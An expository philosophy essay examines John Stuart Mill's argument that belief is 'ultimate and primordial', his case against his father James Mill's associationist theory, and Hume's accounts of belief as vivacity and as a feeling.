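# Whether belief can be analysed or is a basic feature of mind, as John Stuart Mill argued

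## Believing something and merely thinking of it

Belief is the state of taking something to be so. Philosophers and psychologists use the word more widely than people do in conversation, where "I believe so" tends to signal doubt and "I believe in God" conviction. In this wider sense, almost everyone believes that people have heads, that two and two make four and that the mug is still on the desk. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), an encyclopedia article for cognitive scientists, defines it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) has almost the same definition. People ordinarily explain what someone does by that person's beliefs and desires. For example, Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one inside.

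"Regarding as true" and "taking to be so" are near synonyms of "believing", so these definitions help a reader pick out the state but don't explain what being in it consists of. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill doubted that anyone could go much further. In 1869 he brought out a new edition of *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*, which his father, James Mill, had published forty years earlier, and added long notes where he thought the argument fell short. In the note on belief, he wrote that he could see no escape from the opinion that the difference between thinking of something real and merely picturing it is "ultimate and primordial".

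Whether Mill was right matters because we need to know what belief is to decide whether an infant, a dog or a chess computer has beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini add large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to these hard cases.

### One content, several attitudes

A woman on her way to work remembers that she locked her front door this morning. She might instead only imagine that she had locked it, to pass the time, or suppose that she had, to work out how a burglar could have got in. Or she might wonder whether she locked it.

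Each time, she has the same thing in mind, namely that she locked the door this morning. Philosophers call this the content of her state, meaning what the state represents as being the case. Different words can express the same content, as "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do in two languages. An attitude is the way a mind holds a content, such as remembering, imagining, supposing, wondering, hoping or fearing. Content and attitude can vary separately, so one person may hope for what another doubts and a third dreads.

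Remembering, in the sense that matters here, involves belief. A woman who remembers locking the door believes that she locked it. Imagining, supposing and wondering do not require belief, and a person who does only these has a mere thought, which means she has the content in mind without taking it to be true or false. Disbelief is more than a mere thought, because if she is sure that she left the door unlocked, she believes the opposite. A person can also imagine something she believes. She can picture turning the key for amusement while knowing that she turned it, though her knowledge doesn't come from the imagining.

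When one person believes something and another only imagines it, what does the believer have that the imaginer lacks? Mill asked how "thinking of a reality" differs, for the person doing it, from calling up an imaginary scene. Adding something to the content of the belief does not explain the difference, at least not in any simple way. If the believer's content is that she *really* locked the door, the imaginer can imagine that she really locked it, and the two contents are the same again.

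Some psychologists would object to the idea that people first think of a claim and only later come to believe it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini contrast two theories of how people acquire beliefs. On the Cartesian theory, a person who meets a new claim can choose to accept it, reject it or suspend judgment. On the Spinozan theory, people automatically believe every claim they meet, and rejecting it afterwards takes attention and effort. If the Spinozan theory is correct, a person merely thinks of a claim only after withdrawing belief in it. That would still leave Mill's question open, because a theory about the order of thought and belief doesn't explain what changes when a person stops believing a claim but still has it in mind.

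A person can believe something without thinking of it at the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely dwells on it. His belief is occurrent when the judgment comes to the front of his mind. The rest of the time, even when he is asleep, it is a standing or dispositional belief. People talk about abilities in the same way, as when they say that Corina runs a six-minute mile even though she is sitting down. There are also tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would assent to at once. Most people who know that there are eight planets have never thought about whether there are fewer than eleven, but it would be odd to deny that they believe it.

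In what follows, "belief" covers a state of this kind whether or not the person is thinking about it at the moment. Imagining, by contrast, is always occurrent, since nobody pictures a locked door while her attention is wholly elsewhere. The neatest comparison is therefore between imagining and occurrent belief, as in Mill's examples, but at any given time people are not thinking about most of what they believe.

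### What an analysis would have to deliver

Mill opened the new edition by explaining the purpose of analysis. He wrote that a scientist tries to make the list of ultimate truths as short as possible. Newton shortened it by bringing falling stones and moving planets under one law of gravitation. Chemists shortened it in a different way, by discovering that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, which are quite unlike water but present in every particle of it. A chemist's kind of analysis, applied to belief, would identify the ingredients or conditions that together distinguish the woman who remembers from the woman who imagines.

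Those conditions would have to hold whenever someone believes something and fail whenever someone merely thinks of it. They would have to cover Harry when he is asleep as well as when he winces at a tie. They would also have to state what belief consists in, and a useful sign of belief would not be enough. If the woman cannot tell whether she remembers locking the door or only pictures it, finding the key in her left pocket may settle the matter for her, but remembering does not consist in having the key there.

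A good analysis should also explain why belief has the consequences it does. The woman who believes that the door is locked stays on the train and draws further conclusions, such as that the cleaner will need the spare key. If a neighbour rings to say that the door is wide open, she is surprised, and she has made a mistake, whereas the woman who merely imagines a locked door has not, however inaccurate her picture is.

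An analysis of belief must distinguish it from similar states, such as acceptance, which is philosophers' term for treating a matter as settled for some purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of someone about to climb a ladder. He may believe that the ladder is stable but decline to treat the matter as settled until he has tested it, because the consequences of a fall would be so serious. Acceptance is closer to being voluntary than belief is, and scientists who work within a theory they do not think is literally true accept it without believing it.

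Confidence seems to be belief under another name, so saying that a believer has more confidence than someone who merely thinks of a claim would not explain what belief is. Confidence comes in degrees, and there is a standard way to measure it. A person's degree of belief in a claim is the highest price he would, or should, pay for a bet that pays 1 unit if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, for example, should pay up to 0.75. This number measures the strength of the state but does not explain what the state is. Degree of belief also does not match belief exactly. Many people find it natural to say that the holder of one ticket in a huge fair lottery does not believe that she will lose, though her degree of belief in losing may be 0.9999. Yet she believes that her son is at school, with less confidence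 than that.

Philosophers often describe a belief as a sentence in a "belief box" in the head. Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out that the box is a metaphor that only marks an assumed difference in function between believing a claim and supposing or imagining it. It does not explain what belief adds to merely thinking of the claim.

Many things could distinguish believing something from merely thinking of it. The believer's thought might be more vivid than the imaginer's, or a special feeling might accompany it. Believing might be a distinct kind of mental act. It might consist in dispositions, which are tendencies to act, feel or reason in a certain way under certain conditions, or in a functional role, which is the pattern of causes and effects that a state has within a mind. Or the difference might lie in the representation, the internal state that stands for something and can be correct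 or incorrect about it. The relevant feature could be the representation's format (whether it is structured like a sentence, a map or a picture) or its causal history.

### Three senses of "primitive"

Anyone who finds all of these analyses inadequate may conclude that belief is primitive, meaning that it cannot be analysed into anything simpler. Calling belief primitive can mean three quite different things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

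One claim is that belief is *introspectively simple*, meaning that a person who attends to her own believing can find no parts in it. Another is that it is *indefinable*, meaning that nobody can say what belief is without using the notion of belief. The boldest is that belief is *fundamental*, meaning that nothing else in nature constitutes it, just as nothing more basic makes up an electron's charge, as far as physicists know.

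The fact that a mental state seems simple when we introspect does not show that it is basic. Someone who attends to the taste of salt finds a single quality with no parts she can pick out, and she could not convey it to a person who had never tasted it. Physiologists can nonetheless say a lot about what happens when she has that taste. Sodium ions enter cells on her tongue, and those cells set off signals to the brain. Some philosophers would reply that these events only cause the taste, and that the felt quality is something further. They may be right, but they need a separate argument for that, because tasting does not detect ions or nerve signals, and the taste would seem just as simple to her whether or not such things made it up.

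James Mill gave the example of a wheel with the seven colours of the spectrum on its segments, which looks uniformly white when it spins fast. He took the white to be a sensation compounded of all seven that only appears simple, and he thought many ideas are like this. The idea of gold seems to be one thing, but it contains ideas of colour, hardness, extension and weight that take effort to separate. One could object that the seven colours might produce the white without being parts of it. Either way, looking carefully at the white would not reveal how it came about.

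Arguments that belief cannot be defined usually rely on an example like this one. Suppose someone tries to define the belief that it is raining as a tendency to take an umbrella. The definition fails for people who enjoy getting wet, and for people who do not know that umbrellas keep off water. Repairing it requires adding that the person *believes* umbrellas keep off water and *wants* to stay dry, so the definition now uses the word it was meant to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957, and it did much to discredit attempts to define belief by outward behaviour alone. Philosophers still dispute whether a more ingenious definition could avoid the circularity.

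Even if no account could analyse belief, it would not follow that belief is fundamental. No one can explain buying without mentioning selling, yet purchases are not basic constituents of nature. Similarly, philosophers can accept that beliefs and desires make sense only in terms of each other and still hold that believers are entirely physical.

Fundamentality is also the hardest of the three to establish, because the usual evidence for it is that attempts at analysis have failed so far. Mill acknowledged this limit in chemistry. He counted sixty or seventy elements and said that calling them simple means only that chemists have "not hitherto" found a way to decompose them. Physicists later found that the atoms of all these elements have parts. Mill's phrase about belief, "ultimate and primordial", does not by itself show which kind of primitiveness he meant.

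### Sensations, ideas and association

The question took the form it did in 1869 because both Mills accepted associationism, which tried to explain mental life by the way ideas become linked. John Stuart Mill credited the physician David Hartley with first seeing clearly how much this principle could explain, and his own father, James Mill, with reviving it after decades of neglect.

James Mill began with two kinds of mental item, sensations and ideas. A sensation is what a person has when an object is acting on the senses, such as the sight of the sun or the burn of a spark from a candle. An idea is a copy of a sensation that remains or returns when the sensation is gone. James Mill could still think of the sun with his eyes shut, and this idea resembled the sensation more closely than anything else could, though he never confused the two. His use of "idea" is narrower than the ordinary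 one and covers things like the look of a brass key or the click of a bolt, brought to mind in its absence.

The one law governing how ideas arise is that they come in the order in which the sensations came. If the sensations occurred together, so do the ideas, so a person who has repeatedly seen a violin while hearing it will think of the instrument's look along with its tone. If the sensations came one after another, so do the ideas, which is why someone who has learned the Lord's Prayer by heart can recite it easily but struggles to say it backwards. Links between ideas grow stronger with frequent repetition, and they are also stronger when the original experience was vivid. Some patients, for example, could never again bear the sight of the surgeon who had operated on them. Ideas that often occur together also merge, so that the colour, hardness, shape and weight of a stone become the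 single idea of a stone.

James Mill hoped to explain the rest of thought, including memory, reasoning and belief, using only sensations, ideas and the links between them. But the woman who remembers locking the door and the woman who imagines locking it can have the same train of ideas: the key, the stiffness of the lock, the click. Within these limits, he attributed the difference between the women to the strength of the links. His son replied that belief involves some further element that is not an idea.

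## Mill's argument that belief is not a difference between ideas

### James Mill's theory

James Mill held that people believe two facts go together when they cannot think of one without thinking of the other. Everyone has always seen dropped stones fall, so the idea of letting a stone go brings with it the idea of its falling. He argued that having the two ideas joined in this way is the same thing as believing that the stone will fall. Crows fly west as often as east, so the idea of a crow is not linked to either direction, and a person who thinks of a crow expects neither. He called a link inseparable, or indissoluble, when no effort can break it, and he thought every belief about events beyond one's present sensations and ideas consisted of such links.

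He needed no link to explain belief in a present sensation, because he held that having a pain and believing that one has it are one state with two names. Believing that there is a rose on the garden wall requires more, because the eye supplies only colour. The belief adds the ideas of walking up to the rose, touching it and smelling it, all joined inseparably to the idea of oneself having those sensations. He explained trust in other people's reports by the same law. He remarked that the greatest liars tell the truth a thousand times for every lie, so hearing someone describe an event calls up the idea of a real event.

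James Mill expected the objection that people do not merely have an idea of tomorrow but believe that it will come. He answered that they have the idea inseparably, because morning has always followed night, and that nobody could point to anything more in the belief. In support he gave cases that, he said, everyone would call belief and attribute to association alone. A ventriloquist's audience cannot help believing that the voice comes from somewhere else. A passenger on a fast ship believes that only the other ship is moving. Someone who has just spun round several times believes that the world is turning. A man who could walk safely along a narrow ridge on the ground would probably fall off the same ridge on a high roof because he is afraid of falling, and James Mill took fear to imply belief.

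The theory applied to error as well as knowledge. John Locke had traced prejudices to accidental links between ideas, such as the one a maid creates in a child's mind between goblins and darkness. James Mill gave the same account of sound beliefs, which he thought differed from prejudices only because their links match the connections between things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he educated his son on associationist principles, starting with Greek at the age of three. John Stuart Mill nevertheless rejected the theory, though he thought that a proof of it would be "the greatest of all the triumphs of the Association Psychology".

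### Telescopes, ghosts and sunsets

Mill first dismissed the objection that if belief were an indissoluble association of ideas, nobody could ever change an opinion. His father meant only that the person cannot separate the ideas at present, so Mill dropped the word "indissoluble" and kept "inseparable". He granted that inseparable associations very often produce beliefs. He thought philosophers were especially prone to this, since many of them had argued that whatever we cannot separate in thought must be united in fact. He denied only that the association *is* the belief. To show this, he gave cases where people have the association without the belief, and others where they have the belief without the association.

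A distant house looks near through a telescope. James Mill said that the observer believes it is near, although reflection corrects the belief at once. John Stuart Mill replied that nobody believes this, "except perhaps an inexperienced child". The house still looks near however well the observer understands lenses, so the association is as inseparable as any could be, yet the observer's opinion about where the house is doesn't change. People who have been spinning usually say that the world *seems* to turn, and Mill thought they described their state better than his father had.

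James Mill's favourite example was ordinary eyesight, and his son used it against him too. Most people think that they see how far away things are. By 1869, most people who had studied vision thought that the eye receives only light and colour and that the mind infers distance. They still had the same association as everyone else, and could not separate a tree's colour from its distance when they looked at it, but they no longer believed that they saw the distance.

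James Mill could answer that the false belief exists for a moment and then gives way. He said this of people who firmly deny that there are ghosts but dread them in the dark. Dread implies belief, he wrote, and "we need not stay to prove" it. His son, John Stuart Mill, thought this did need proof, because a frightening image can produce fear by itself, without the person taking it for real even briefly. People do mistake images for facts in dreams, but there they mistake all their images for facts, which is not the normal state of a mind.

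Mill then argued that momentary belief would damage the theory even if it occurred. In daylight the man is convinced that there are no ghosts in the dark. If this conviction were an inseparable association between darkness and the absence of ghosts, darkness could not make him think of ghosts, but it does so every night. He therefore fully believes something even though the association behind it is separable. James Mill could answer that the association is inseparable during the day, but even then the man has to think of ghosts in the dark to deny that they are there.

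The ghost example is weaker evidence than the telescope example. What a frightened man believes is debatable, but it would be odd to say that an astronomer believes the moon is just above the roof whenever she looks through a telescope.

Sunset is a case of belief without an inseparable association. Before Copernicus, people associated sunset with a moving sun and believed that the sun moved. The best defence Mill could find for his father's theory was that astronomers' evidence that the earth turns built up a rival association, which gradually weakened and replaced the old one. The theory still requires the new association to become inseparable before anyone believes that the earth turns. Mill allowed that this sometimes happens, and that scientists have come to find inconceivable what their predecessors thought necessary. But it has not happened with sunset, because educated people are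 sure that the earth turns and still see the sun go down. Many told Mill that they could not see it any other way. Mill himself could picture either the earth tilting up or the sun dipping, much as a person can imagine the motion in either of two passing trains.

So he could picture both hypotheses but believed only one, and neither association was inseparable. Educated people reject the picture that comes closest to being inseparable, that of the sun sinking. Anyone who measured belief by strength of association would wrongly conclude that they believe it. Mill had made a similar point about the falling stone. We can easily imagine a stone hanging in the air, he wrote, and the images of it falling and hanging may alternate in the mind. Which of them we believe "depends on what is termed Evidence".

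John Stuart Mill also complained that the theory leaves no difference between the beliefs of the wise, who follow evidence, and those of fools, who have merely taken something into their heads. James Mill could answer that both believe, but only the wise man's associations match the world. The critic and historian Leslie Stephen gave a stronger version of the complaint in *The English Utilitarians* (1900). Stephen argued that sound and unsound associations are both facts about someone's mind, and facts, unlike propositions, are not true or false. James Mill had not explained how a link between ideas can be mistaken.

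### Memory and expectation

If the strength of the link between ideas does not distinguish believing from imagining, Mill still had to find what does. He narrowed the question by arguing that every belief is either a memory or an expectation.

Mill understood expectation broadly. A man who believes that St Paul's Cathedral exists believes that he has seen it, that he will see it when he next goes there, and that he would see it if he were there now. To believe in any physical object, on this view, is to expect certain sensations under certain conditions. Mill treated beliefs about the distant past in the same way. He saw no essential difference between believing that he would have heard Cicero had he been in the Forum and believing that he would hear Gladstone if he went to the House of Commons. To believe a witness is to believe the fact that the witness asserts, which is also a fact of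 this kind. Even someone who believes in a thing that no one can see or touch expects that it could affect some mind in some way. Mill took memory to be the basis of all these expectations, because we form them from what we remember.

Some beliefs do not fit this analysis easily. For example, it is hard to say what experience people expect when they believe that there is no largest prime number. Mill set aside "merely verbal" assertions, which only report how we use words, but the claim about primes does not seem to be one.

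The reduction also does not tell us what believing is, since expecting rain already involves believing that it will rain. Mill did not think it did. He wanted a manageable test case, and he thought that anyone who could say how remembering a real event differs from imagining one could also explain belief in general.

### Lafayette and Falstaff

James Mill wrote that memory contains everything imagination does, and also the idea of having been there. When he remembered George III opening Parliament, he had ideas of the king, the throne and the paper in the king's hand, together with an idea of himself seeing and hearing them. When he remembered something he had only thought about, such as the cave of the Cyclops in Homer, the added idea was of himself imagining it. On this account, a man can tell what he witnessed from what he read because the first memory includes an idea of himself perceiving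 the thing, while the second includes an idea of himself conceiving it.

This account explains how some liars come to believe a false story by telling it often. James Mill suggested that telling the story at first reminds the liar of making it up. The liar hurries past that idea and dwells on himself as the hero, until the link to making it up fades and he takes the story for something that happened.

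Mill answered that the idea of having seen a thing is not enough, and that one must also believe that one saw it. In a long note, he supported this by comparing his ideas of General Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution, and Sir John Falstaff, the fictional fat knight in Shakespeare's *Henry IV*. He had once met Lafayette and talked with him briefly. His ideas of the two men were otherwise much alike, because he had put together nearly all of his picture of Lafayette, and all of his picture of Falstaff, from other sources.

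On James Mill's theory, his son has an idea of himself seeing Lafayette but only an idea of himself thinking of Falstaff. But John Stuart Mill could also vividly imagine himself seeing Falstaff. He could imagine standing on the battlefield at Shrewsbury while the knight talked over Hotspur's body, or sitting in the tavern while he boasted about the men in buckram. He found it as hard to remove himself as a spectator from these scenes as from most things he had really witnessed. He thought of himself as merely imagining a scene only when something reminded him that it was fictitious. Someone who imagines a scene can therefore have an idea of himself witnessing it, and adding that idea does not turn the imagined scene into a memory.

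Earlier in the book, when Mill asked whether there can be ideas of ideas, he considered whether the idea of having *seen* something differs from the idea of having *thought of* it. When he imagined himself thinking of the colour of snow, and then imagined himself seeing it, he had the same white image each time and noticed no difference even in its intensity. His thought of Mont Blanc was a faint copy of the sight of it, but his present thought of Falstaff was the same thought he had when he first read Shakespeare, altered a little by time, rather than a copy of it. If he was right, nothing marks a thought as the thought of an earlier thought, and a person who remembers having seen something need not have any ideas that a person who remembers having thought of it lacks. The difference between them is then something other than an idea, and Mill called it belief.

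John Stuart Mill also objected to James Mill's appeal to the self. People get their notion of a lasting self from remembering, he argued, so James Mill was "explaining a thing by the thing".

Lafayette and Falstaff are not an ideal pair, because the ideas of them differ in many ways that have nothing to do with belief. It would have been cleaner for Mill to compare his real conversation with Lafayette with an invented second one. Another pair in his notes, Pericles and Hamlet, is better in one respect. Mill knew both only from other people's words, so no idea of himself as witness could explain why he believed that Pericles had existed. James Mill would have explained it by saying that reliable testimony irresistibly calls up the idea of a *real* event. On that account, believing differs from imagining only in including the idea that the thing is real, but a playgoer can imagine Hamlet as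 real without believing in him.

Mill's account of memory is also incomplete. He ended his note by saying that belief "is the difference between Memory and Imagination", but it is at most part of the difference. As Mill himself observed, a person may believe, on other people's authority, that he has seen a thing he does not remember seeing. Suppose a man's parents tell him that as an infant he met Lafayette. If he believes them and pictures the meeting, he has the ideas and the belief but still does not remember it.

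### The charge of circularity

James Mill had another way of telling memory from imagination. He said that sensations occur alongside other sensations, and ideas alongside other ideas. If people can tell a sensation from an idea by what accompanies it, they might tell what they experienced from what they only thought by remembering what accompanied it.

Mill agreed that the companions help in moments of doubt. Someone who wakes from a dream quickly recognises the bedroom as the real world because everything in it is connected in the usual order. But he denied that anyone could have first learned the difference from them. To conclude that an item is a sensation because it is surrounded by sensations, a person must already know that the surrounding items are sensations. If she can tell that only from their own companions, she must first know that those are sensations too, and so on without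 end.

Mill brought the same charge against the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain, who contributed many notes to the 1869 edition. Bain had pointed out that what we see changes whenever we move, while a mental picture stays the same however we move. Mill answered that we could never have discovered this without first knowing which were sights and which were mental pictures. One can add that if a person *imagines* walking round a mountain, the imagined view changes too, so to apply Bain's test she must know that she is really walking.

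This objection is convincing against a rule that people consciously follow, but less convincing against a description of how the mind works. A sieve separates sand from gravel without anything first identifying the grains, and a mind might react differently to an item depending on what comes with it, without first classifying what comes with it. James Mill's list could then roughly describe what the mind reacts to, though it would take experiments to find out whether people sort their memories in some such way.

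### The argument in steps

Mill never set his reasoning out in order, but it comes to something like this:

1. Anyone who remembers a real event believes that it happened, and someone who merely imagines an event does not.
2. The imaginer can have every kind of idea that the rememberer has, including an idea of himself as a witness.
3. People can have an inseparable association without the matching belief, and a belief without an inseparable association.
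4. So belief consists neither in which ideas a person has nor in how tightly they are linked (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Every belief is a memory or an expectation, and expectation depends on memory.
6. So every belief contains some element besides ideas and their links (from 4 and 5).
7. Those who try to explain this element by the idea of the self, or by what accompanies sensations, take it for granted.
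8. So the element is "ultimate and primordial".

The claim about inseparable associations (3) is the most secure, and it is enough to refute James Mill without the Falstaff example. Anyone can check it at a window in the evening. The claim that remembering involves believing (1) is nearly true by definition, in the sense of "remember" that John Stuart Mill had in mind.

The claim that imaginers can have every kind of idea that rememberers have (2) is shakier. Mill supported it by introspection, and another person might find something he missed. The reduction of belief to memory and expectation (5) is doubtful for the reasons already given, but the argument hardly depends on it, because the sunset example is not a case of memory and leads to the same negative result.

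The last step of Mill's argument is the weak one. He showed that two explanations of the missing element are circular, but it does not follow that every explanation must be.

### Differences that Mill left out

Ideas can differ in more ways than Mill considered. For instance, some are more vivid than others. He mentioned in passing that an idea can be almost as vivid as a sensation, but he did not ask whether vividness might distinguish belief from imagination.

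Ideas also vary in how far we can change them at will. Mill could move Falstaff to another tavern and still be imagining Falstaff, but if he moved his conversation with Lafayette to another room, he would no longer be remembering it. However, an idea can be involuntary without being believed. A tune can run through a person's head against her will, and thoughts of ghosts come uninvited to people who do not believe in them.

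A more serious omission is how a scene connects with the rest of a person's life. Bain gave the example of remembering that he had meant to say something but not whether he had said it. His explanation was that a real event is linked to what came before and after it and, through later events, to the present. When he has forgotten these links, he can no longer tell what he did from what he only intended to do. Mill could have replied that he was able to imagine a before and an after for Falstaff too, including the ride to Shrewsbury and the ride home. But the imagined ride would eventually contradict what he remembered doing that week.

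Mill compared scenes one at a time, and a difference of this sort would not show up in the scene itself. The same holds for his astronomer. Her picture of a turning earth may be no stronger than her picture of a sinking sun, but it fits with what she thinks about the seasons, the stars and the time in other countries. If belief consists in connections like these, it can be analysed, contrary to Mill, even though he was right that it is not a difference between the ideas themselves. His negative conclusion (4) is compatible with many positive theories of belief.

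To avoid going round in a circle, though, an account of this kind would have to describe the connections without mentioning belief.

### "Ultimate and primordial"

Mill had one positive reason for concluding that belief is a basic feature of mind. His father accepted that the difference between a sensation and an idea is ultimate and that people simply feel it. Mill thought it no harder to say the same about the difference between believing and imagining, which he called "almost another aspect of the same difference".

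The comparison doesn't quite work. A person looking at Mont Blanc and a person thinking of it are in different states now, so it is plausible that the difference can simply be felt. But a person remembering the mountain and a person imagining it both have only ideas now, as Mill himself insisted when he attacked his father's appeal to two selves. He therefore could not use the first difference to prove that the second is basic too. He could say at most that a theory with one basic distinction might reasonably contain another.

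James Mill would have called his son's opinion an admission of defeat. He had complained about philosophers who attributed our confidence in the future to instinct, which he called "a name for nothing but our own ignorance". His son's wording gives the complaint some support. John Stuart Mill "confessed" that he could see no escape from the opinion, and immediately after stating it at length he returned to his father's text to look for a way of analysing the difference further. In an earlier note he had predicted that the difference between memory and imagination would "probably long continue to perplex philosophers", which suggests that he did not consider the question closed.

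Mill made progress by his own standards when he argued that the puzzles about memory, expectation, physical objects and the self all lead back to a single difference. He established that associationists cannot build belief out of ideas and the links between them. He also reported that belief has no parts anyone can find by introspection, a claim others can check against their own experience. But showing that belief is a basic constituent of nature would need a different kind of argument, which he did not offer.

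### Stephen's and Mandt's readings

Mill described belief as recognising something as a reality in nature, and contrasted it with regarding the thing as a mere thought of our own. Stephen objected that regarding something as a mere thought also involves belief. A man who judges that Falstaff is a fiction believes something, just as he does when he judges that Lafayette was real, and he could be wrong about either. Stephen added that even a dream is a real dream. Association might put together the picture of each man, but it would not supply the judgment that one is fictional and the other real.

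He was right about Mill's wording, and the correction affects the main example. "I met Lafayette" and "I have only read about Falstaff" are both beliefs, so comparing them does not isolate what belief adds to a mere thought. Mill needed someone who pictures Falstaff in the tavern and has no opinion about whether he existed, such as a child who is halfway through the play and hasn't wondered whether it is history. Once the child decides either way, she has a new belief, but her picture of the tavern may be unchanged. Mill's argument still holds with this example, and it now applies to disbelief as well.

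Stephen overstated his point when he said that we believe or disbelieve in a thing as soon as we think about it. A scholar can wonder for years whether Homer existed without believing or disbelieving that he did.

He nevertheless agreed with Mill that belief is primordial. He thought that it belongs to the mind's activity in judging, whatever it concludes, and the German philosopher Franz Brentano had already used Mill's note to support a similar view. Stephen also noticed an awkward resemblance between Mill's conclusion and the doctrines of Thomas Reid, the Scottish defender of common sense, and of the intuitionists, who held that we know some truths directly, without relying on experience. Mill had written a long book against them. But he could accept that *believing* is a basic state without accepting that any particular belief is beyond question, and the astronomers in his own example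 gave up a belief that had once seemed as certain as any.

*Mill's Two Views on Belief* (Mandt, 1984) credits Mill with more than one view of belief. It starts from a general difficulty for empiricists. If knowledge consists only of ideas following and joining one another, the mind is a passive spectator of its own contents and cannot begin anything. Mill's note allows the mind to be both a spectator and an agent. When he compares Lafayette with Falstaff, he observes what passes through his mind and reports an element he cannot analyse. When he discusses illusions, he describes cautious people who distrust their own associations and wait for evidence before they believe. He also agreed with Bain that we believe what we are ready to act on, though he thought something in the thought itself must explain this readiness.

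These two pictures of belief are compatible, since evidence might determine when a person has a state that has no parts. But Mill never explained how evidence could produce or remove an element about which he could say only that it exists.

Mandt observes that because Mill also treated the difference between sensations and ideas as ultimate, he could bring sensation into his account of belief without asking how vivid ideas are. David Hume, the best-known empiricist to write about belief before Mill, had made vividness central to his own account.

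## Belief as vividness or as a feeling

### Hume's lively ideas

Hume had reached the negative half of Mill's conclusion 130 years earlier. In *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that a believer has no idea that a disbeliever lacks. If someone tells Hume that Caesar died in his bed, Hume disagrees but fully understands the claim, so he must have all the ideas that the speaker has. Nor does the believer add an idea of existence. Hume thought that nobody has such an idea apart from the ideas of particular things, and that his idea of God was the same whether he merely thought of God or believed in him.

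Mill thought the remaining difference might be beyond analysis, but Hume thought he could find it by elimination. Hume called sensations and passions "impressions" and took ideas to be fainter copies of them. He argued that the only way to change an idea without making it an idea of something else is to change its "force and vivacity", just as a shade of colour can become brighter and still be the same shade. Since belief changes an idea without changing what it is an idea of, he concluded that belief must consist in extra vivacity.

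Hume also explained where the vivacity comes from. Suppose a man who has always felt heat near flames sees a flame across the room. The sight makes him think of heat, and some of the force of the sight passes to that idea, so he believes the flame is hot. Hume therefore defined a belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression".

Hume meant his account to cover only matters of fact beyond what a person is perceiving now. Even there it leaves a lot out, as H. H. Price pointed out in his lecture *Hume's Analysis of Belief*. A man can believe that water expands when it freezes while he looks at his desk and listens to the traffic, and neither impression has anything to do with ice. Price mentions a reply suggested by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that nobody really has general beliefs, only habits of forming particular ones, such as that this water will expand. But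 one person's belief that whales are fish contradicts another's belief that they are mammals, and habits can't contradict each other.

Hume could drop the present impression from his definition of belief and keep the vivacity. This would still answer Mill, who never asked whether a believed idea is livelier than an imagined one.

### A gripping novel and a dull fact

Hume gave the example of two people reading the same book, one as a romance and the other as true history. Both get the same ideas in the same order. But Hume wrote that the reader who believes the book enters more deeply into the characters' concerns and even forms a notion of their faces, while the other has only a "faint and languid" conception of it all.

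Many readers of novels would report that fiction can be more vivid to them than things they believe. Jacovides (2024), in *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief*, compares imagining Dracula biting Lucy with believing that Dover is the capital of Delaware. The Dracula scene is likely to be much more vivid, though we don't believe it, and we can believe a dull fact however faint our idea of it is.

Hume might reply that this comparison is unfair because the contents differ. Perhaps believing a thing need only be livelier than imagining *that same thing*. The woman who locked her front door provides a test. On the train she dimly remembers locking it and believes that it is locked. When a neighbour rings to say that the door is wide open, she stops believing this, but she now pictures the same thing, the door shut with the key turned, far more sharply than before.

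Bertrand Russell noticed that a tired man may picture a friend's face very clearly but horribly distorted, and distrust the image despite its clearness. Vividness might still be a clue to what really happened, and experiments on the strength of imagery can test that. Franz Brentano objected more generally to treating belief as any sort of intensity.

Hume came to see the difficulty himself and, according to Jacovides, it was poetry that changed his mind. In 1739 he had written that poetic ideas are always fainter than beliefs, though an inspired poet comes close to believing. In the passage that replaced this one, he allowed that a poem may show us things more vividly than a history does, but insisted that something in the history still has more force, even if it moves the imagination less.

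### Hume's second thoughts

In the *Appendix* to the *Treatise*, published late in 1740, Hume admitted that he had been wrong to say that two ideas of the same object can differ only in force and vivacity. He wrote that it would have been nearer the truth to say that they can differ only in their *feeling*. This removed a premise from his original argument, so he needed a new one.

Hume now argued that belief must be either an added idea or a feeling. People can combine their ideas as they please, so if belief were an added idea, they could believe whatever they liked. They can't, so he concluded that belief is a feeling. In another new passage, which Jacovides quotes, two people have been through the same event, but one has forgotten it. That person understands every word of the other's account without remembering the event, until some detail brings it all back. The ideas are the same as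 a moment earlier, Hume wrote, but they feel different, and the person now assents to them.

This is very close to Mill's comparison and is a better case than Lafayette and Falstaff because it keeps the person and the event the same.

Hume had trouble saying what the feeling was. He tried "force", "vivacity", "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness", then admitted that nobody could explain it perfectly and that "its true and proper name is belief". He repeated the admission in 1748 in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. Price takes it as a sign that Hume had never meant "lively idea" to mean a vivid mental picture, which he could easily have described. Jacovides thinks Hume did change his view, and separates two things Hume had failed to distinguish, the brightness of an image and a second kind of vivacity that makes us assent. Hume's retraction makes Jacovides's reading more natural,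 though he and Price agree on Hume's final view.

Unlike Mill, Hume thought belief might be explained. If the feeling of belief is unlike any other, he wrote, we must despair of explaining its causes and treat it as "an original principle of the human mind". If it resembles something else, we may be able to trace it to more general principles. Hume thought a believed idea resembles a sensation in its firmness and its hold on the mind, and gets both from the sensation that prompted it.

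Hume conceded that he could neither fully describe the feeling of belief nor define it in other terms. He still thought he could explain how belief arises, so he did not concede that it is fundamental. But explaining what causes belief does not explain what belief is. A person could know that long experience of flames makes people believe they are hot without knowing what that belief consists in.

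Hume differs from Mill, then, in likening belief to sensation. The gap is narrower than it seems, because Mill himself had compared the difference between believing and imagining to the difference between a sensation and an idea. The likeness is also hard to find in dull cases. Price says, in explaining Hume, that someone who sees a flame almost feels the heat, but nobody who believes that Dover is the capital of Delaware almost sees anything.

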